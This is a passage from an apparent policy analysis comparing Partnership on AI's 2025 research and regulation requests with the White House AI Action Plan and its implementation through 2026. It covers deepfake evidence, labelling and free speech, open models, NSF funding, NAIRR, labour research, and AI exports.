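NIST scores detectors with a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine items wrongly flagged, at every level of strictness. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that does no better than guessing. This score is useful for comparing tools, but a judge needs to know the error rate at the setting the examiner used. If 10 of 1,000 recordings are fake, and a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones, it will flag about 59 recordings,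 of which about 50 are genuine.

*The End of Reality* (Kellner, 2025) reports that courts were not yet seeing large numbers of deepfakes at the end of 2025. In the two cases it lists, *United States v. Reffitt* and *Huang v. Tesla*, defence lawyers argued that the other side's evidence could be a deepfake. This is an example of the liar's dividend. Better detectors only partly solve the problem, because a lawyer can always say that the newest fakes escape detection. The first step of draft Rule 901(c) addresses it more directly, because a lawyer could not rely on a bare suggestion of forgery.

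### Free speech

The main objection to labelling and removal duties is that whoever decides what is misleading or harmful will sometimes suppress lawful speech. A platform that risks a penalty for leaving an image up, but none for taking one down, has a reason to remove images before checking them, especially under a 48-hour deadline. Compulsory labels are less restrictive, but if audiences read "AI" as "false", a label can discredit an honest documentary. The White House shares some of this distrust. In the Plan, it says that federal policy must not interfere with free expression and calls for removing the word "misinformation" from NIST's risk framework. Leibowicz and Cardona also note that OpenAI's limits on images of public figures stifle satire as well as deception.

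Supporters of labels can reply that a label leaves the work in circulation and adds information to it. Creators can also make disclosure part of the work, as the makers of the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* did by placing halos above people whose faces they had altered. PAI's answer is to attach information about origin to all media and let audiences judge, "without concentrating normative power in the hands of a few companies". This approach is less effective because people already treat labels as judgments about the media.

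The case for removal is much stronger for intimate images. The test is whether the person shown consented, so nobody has to decide what is true, and the images add little to public debate. Victims also cannot recall an image once it has spread. False complaints remain a risk, but platforms can restore images they remove by mistake.

The objection is strongest against PAI's proposal on elections, because that proposal would regulate political speech. Leibowicz and Cardona give the example of a satirical deepfake in which President Biden jokes about his gaffes and mentions how to vote. Some viewers would laugh, but others might believe it and go to the wrong polling place. A disclosure law would have to specify how prominent the label on such a video must be, which PAI's June recommendations leave open.

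## Open models, public research, workers and cooperation abroad

Most of PAI's other requests in June 2025 were for federal research money. They concerned open AI models, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the effects of AI on jobs, and rules that work across borders. The Action Plan has provisions on all four subjects, and PAI welcomed many of them in July. Since then, researchers have gained better access to computing power. However, the President has twice asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half, and the export programme has not yet announced a deal.

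### Open models

Partnership on AI argued in its research-plan comment that open tools had been crucial to America's leading generative AI models. Its examples were the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, and PyTorch, a widely used programming library. It thought companies had little economic reason to build open models, because anyone can get them for free. It repeated its warning that nobody can switch off an open model after release, and added that others can adapt it widely and its use is hard to monitor.

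PAI wanted the government to fund research to promote open models and to identify and address their risks. It said that more data was needed on the safety, security and privacy weaknesses of these models, and that people did not agree on what "open" means for an AI model. It also asked for continued support for two NSF programmes on open-source software, one of which deals with security.

The economic argument is weaker for building open models than for studying their risks. A company can profit from open models without charging for them. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them and now leads an alliance of American companies that support open AI. Companies have much less to gain from studying how people misuse a model after its release.

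In the Action Plan, the White House argues strongly for open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, and businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data they cannot send to an outside company. Academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The White House also thinks open models could become global standards in some areas, and wants the leading ones to be American. It leaves developers to decide whether to release a model openly. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) describes this support as unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

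The Plan's section on open models mentions no risks. Elsewhere, the White House tells CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks and to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Those tests could include open models, but the Plan does not address PAI's concern about recalling a model after release. The Plan therefore promotes open models, as PAI wanted, without meeting its wish to study their risks.

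In July, the Partnership on AI (PAI) welcomed the plan's provisions on open models. It suggested that policymakers keep exploring how people can adopt open systems safely, with responsibility shared between developers and the companies that use their models.

The White House's most ambitious proposal for helping open developers was to improve the market for computing power. A company that needs a lot of it must often sign a long contract with one of the largest cloud providers, and most academics and many start-ups cannot afford such a contract. In a spot market they could buy computing time at the current price, and in a forward market they could fix a price for later. The Wilson Center found that the government had created neither by late August 2026. That month Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to set up platforms for financing computing infrastructure.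 The platforms might help investors pay for data centres, but would not by themselves let small laboratories buy computing time for short periods.

Open models are also missing from some later policy. In August 2026 the White House published a national security technology strategy with 15 critical areas, one of which is AI and autonomy. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the strategy's 24 pages mention neither open weights nor open-source software development. The strategy describes its lists as incomplete, so the omission does not reverse the Action Plan.

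American AI companies disagree about whether open models can be safe. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly called them inherently unsafe, and Nvidia and others formed their alliance in response. The research on risks that PAI requested would help settle this dispute, since both sides are arguing with little public data.

### The National Science Foundation's budget

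PAI asked for continued support for the NSF because it pays for scientific research that nobody else would carry out. This argument fit the government's own priorities, since the agencies said in the NSF's 2025 request for comments on the research plan that they would give particular attention to areas industry was unlikely to address.

PAI wanted the money to cover social as well as technical research. It asked the government to keep funding programmes in the NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, and to broaden them to include research on AI. It also wanted grant reviewers to give weight to projects that bring together academia, civil society and industry. That would favour organisations like PAI, which had worked with the NSF to support research on AI's social and technical sides. To stretch limited federal funds, PAI suggested more partnerships with industry,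 including internships that companies would pay for.

The White House promised in the Plan to prioritise "theoretical, computational, and experimental research" and to publish a new research plan. It did not say how much money it would provide, and it proposed little research on AI's social effects outside the labour market. The Plan could not have guaranteed the money, because it lacks the force of law, as IAPP points out, and Congress sets the NSF's budget.

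The President's budget requests have gone against PAI's advice. He requested $3.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal year 2026, and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* shows that Congress provided 3% less than the year before but 124% more than the President requested.

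For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the administration again asked for about $4 billion for NSF, plus $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) sets aside $655 million for AI, about a sixth of the total without the icebreaker, and cites the Action Plan in support. But *Trump's FY2027 Budget Would Slash NSF Funding by 55 Percent* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the request would give nothing to the social, behavioral and economic sciences directorate. This is the sharpest conflict between PAI's research requests and the administration's policy, because PAI had called for keeping and broadening that directorate.

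Congress has not accepted the cut so far. In April a House subcommittee approved $7 billion, 20% less than the year before, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase in November, as McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. The two chambers had not agreed on a figure by early December, and the government's temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

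Even when Congress approves money, researchers may not receive it on time. At a hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he was not aware of the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Kratsios also announced that the NSF, NASA and other agencies would spend $5 billion on AI for science, although he expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. The $5 billion is for using AI to make discoveries, but PAI had also asked for research on how AI affects people.

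The administration has also proposed letting political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which research the government funds. Thousands of scientists have criticised the proposal. Kratsios defended it by saying that fewer applicants were pursuing groundbreaking ideas, and promised that the NSF would still award grants on merit.

The new research plan that PAI was commenting on does not seem to have been published. The agencies had called it the "2025" plan, but in August 2026 Stan reported that OSTP still owed an AI plan, probably this one. Until it is published, it is unclear whether the government will keep the nine strategies that PAI wanted to preserve.

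### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to computing power, data, AI models and software that government agencies and companies contribute. A university team that can't afford a large cluster of AI chips can apply to use one through NAIRR. PAI asked the government to give the NSF enough money to run the NAIRR pilot.

The White House went somewhat further in the Plan, proposing more partnerships with technology companies and a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR over the long term. PAI welcomed this in July.

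The government has largely done what it promised. The NSF invited bids for a NAIRR operations centre in September 2025, and a year later it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The centre will run a single national portal, train users, and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply the computing. The award of $7 million a year covers running the centre but not large numbers of new chips, so NAIRR will still depend on what its partners choose to contribute. The pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, according to the NSF.

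This is one of the closest matches between PAI's comment and the Plan, but it is very weak evidence that PAI influenced the Plan. The NSF launched the pilot in January 2024, almost a year and a half before PAI published its comment, with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners, as Government Executive (2026) reports. The White House was therefore deciding whether to continue an existing programme that was due to expire in January 2026. The NSF, the companies that supplied NAIRR and the researchers who used it all had reasons to want it to continue.

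Other respondents to the Action Plan RFI wanted similar things. IAPP examined 755 comments from organisations and found that most stressed the need for the public and private sectors to work together, as they do in NAIRR. IAPP did not count how many mentioned NAIRR by name, but the White House would have had ample reason to include it even without PAI's input.

### Jobs and job quality

PAI wanted AI's effects on jobs and the economy to be a research priority in their own right. It asked for more data on how companies adopt AI, on long-term changes in employment and wages, and on how increasingly independent AI agents will affect the labour market. It also wanted researchers to study job quality, including workers' well-being, skills and autonomy.

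Job quality matters because employment figures can miss important changes. Suppose a call centre introduces software that dictates what its staff say and times every pause. If nobody loses their job or takes a pay cut, the official figures stay the same, even though the work has become much worse.

PAI was also concerned about the people who label and check the data used to train AI. It argued that poor working conditions can lead to poor data, and so to unreliable or harmful models. This gives companies and the government a practical reason to care about these workers.

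The White House promised a "worker-first AI agenda" in the Plan and said that AI would complement Americans' work rather than replace it. Its main research proposals were:

- The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis should use data they already collect to study AI adoption, job creation, job losses and wages.
- The Labor Department should set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analyses and plan for different levels of disruption.

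The White House also proposed training in AI skills, tax-free reimbursement for some of that training, and rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI.

These proposals cover PAI's questions about employment and wages well, and using existing data is cheap and quick. But the White House's example, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, tracks AI adoption by firms. An employer's report that it has bought a scheduling system will reveal little about what it is like to work under that system. The Hub is better placed to study job quality because its assigned topics include "the experience of the American worker", though the Plan does not explain what that means.

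In July, the Partnership on AI called the plan's research proposals "a step in the right direction". It wanted the Labor, Education and Commerce departments to involve workers in designing training policies and in studying AI's effects. The plan gave employers a much clearer role than workers. For example, it proposed that employers and training partners develop training programmes together for jobs in building and running AI infrastructure, but that proposal did not mention workers or unions.

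The government has since done more on training than on research. The Labor Department has published a framework for AI literacy, opened an apprenticeship website focused on AI, and announced about $50 million in grants for rapid retraining, according to the Wilson Center. The center found much less evidence of workers receiving training than of agencies announcing programmes, so it is too early to judge the grants.

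The Wilson Center's review, which covers events up to 27 August 2026, does not mention the Workforce Research Hub or any new study by the three statistical agencies. The agencies may have done work that the review missed or the government has not published. But the Hub was supposed to produce regular analyses to guide policy, and without those analyses, Congress and the states have to plan retraining with less information than the White House promised.

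As with NAIRR, the match on training does not show that the White House was following PAI. IAPP found "countless calls" for AI literacy and education in the comments on the Action Plan, and Amazon and Google were among those that asked for help with retraining. A match on job quality would have been more distinctive, but the Plan is vague on that subject.

### Exports and foreign rules

Partnership on AI supported cooperation with American allies on AI research because some risks cross borders, and because authoritarian states might take the lead if the United States withdrew. It cited the joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model by the American and British safety institutes as an example of what cooperation can achieve. It asked for more researcher exchanges and for projects that the NSF would fund jointly with British and Canadian agencies.

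PAI made a new request for research on "interoperability", which here means making different countries' technical and legal requirements work together. Suppose the United States, Japan and Brazil each require developers to document their models and test them for safety. If the countries agree on a common format for the documentation and accept each other's tests, a developer can do the work once, even though the three laws differ. PAI argued that incompatible requirements could place "insurmountable compliance burdens" on American companies, but acknowledged that researchers still had to work out which requirements to align and how.

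The White House's priority in the Plan was to export the full American AI "stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Groups of companies propose packages to the Commerce Department, which selects the best ones. Other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, then help arrange deals that meet American security requirements.

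The administration takes this approach because it believes that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. If American companies do not meet foreign demand, it expects other countries to turn to America's rivals, and allies could come to depend on an adversary's technology. It is also suspicious of international bodies, including the United Nations and the OECD. In its view, too many of their efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for surveillance.

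PAI and the White House both want American companies to face fewer obstacles abroad, and both worry about authoritarian influence. PAI wanted countries to make their rules compatible, while the White House mostly wants other countries to adopt American technology and standards. It is prepared to use pressure, including tariffs, against allies that do not follow American policy on export controls. The closest match to PAI's request is a recommendation that the NIST consortium develop "interoperable techniques and metrics", which concerns measurement rather than law.

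In July PAI responded that international cooperation is "a two-way street". Foreign governments decide for themselves whether American AI meets their needs and local requirements. PAI gave India, Brazil and Germany as examples of large markets where content moderation and sustainable development matter. It also warned that China's rival plan for global AI governance, with its emphasis on equity and national sovereignty, might appeal to many developing countries.

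An executive order created the American AI Exports Program on the day the Plan came out. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by 27 August 2026 but had not publicly named any priority packages, according to the Wilson Center. The Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, both federal lenders, had prepared to support exports, but the Wilson Center found no public financing commitment for a selected package.

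The 78 applications do not yet resolve the problem PAI warned about. They came from sellers, so they show that American companies want the government's help, not that foreign governments want the products. Diplomacy has produced somewhat better evidence of foreign interest. In June 2026 the United States held the second summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on AI infrastructure and supply chains, and 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunities. Signing a statement is a much smaller commitment, however, than building public services on American models. The summit also discussed common standards, which could eventually bring the government closer to PAI's position.

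Foreign buyers also have reason to be cautious because Washington can cut off their access to a closed American model at short notice. It showed this in June 2026, when temporary export controls limited non-US persons' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. PAI did not raise this risk in July 2025.

Open models would reduce this risk, because a country can keep running a copy on its own computers. Kratsios made a similar case to Asian and Pacific governments in 2025, linking open models to sovereignty, privacy and the ability to adapt AI to local needs. A government that wants its own rules on content moderation could modify an open model to follow them, without waiting for the United States to agree on a common standard.
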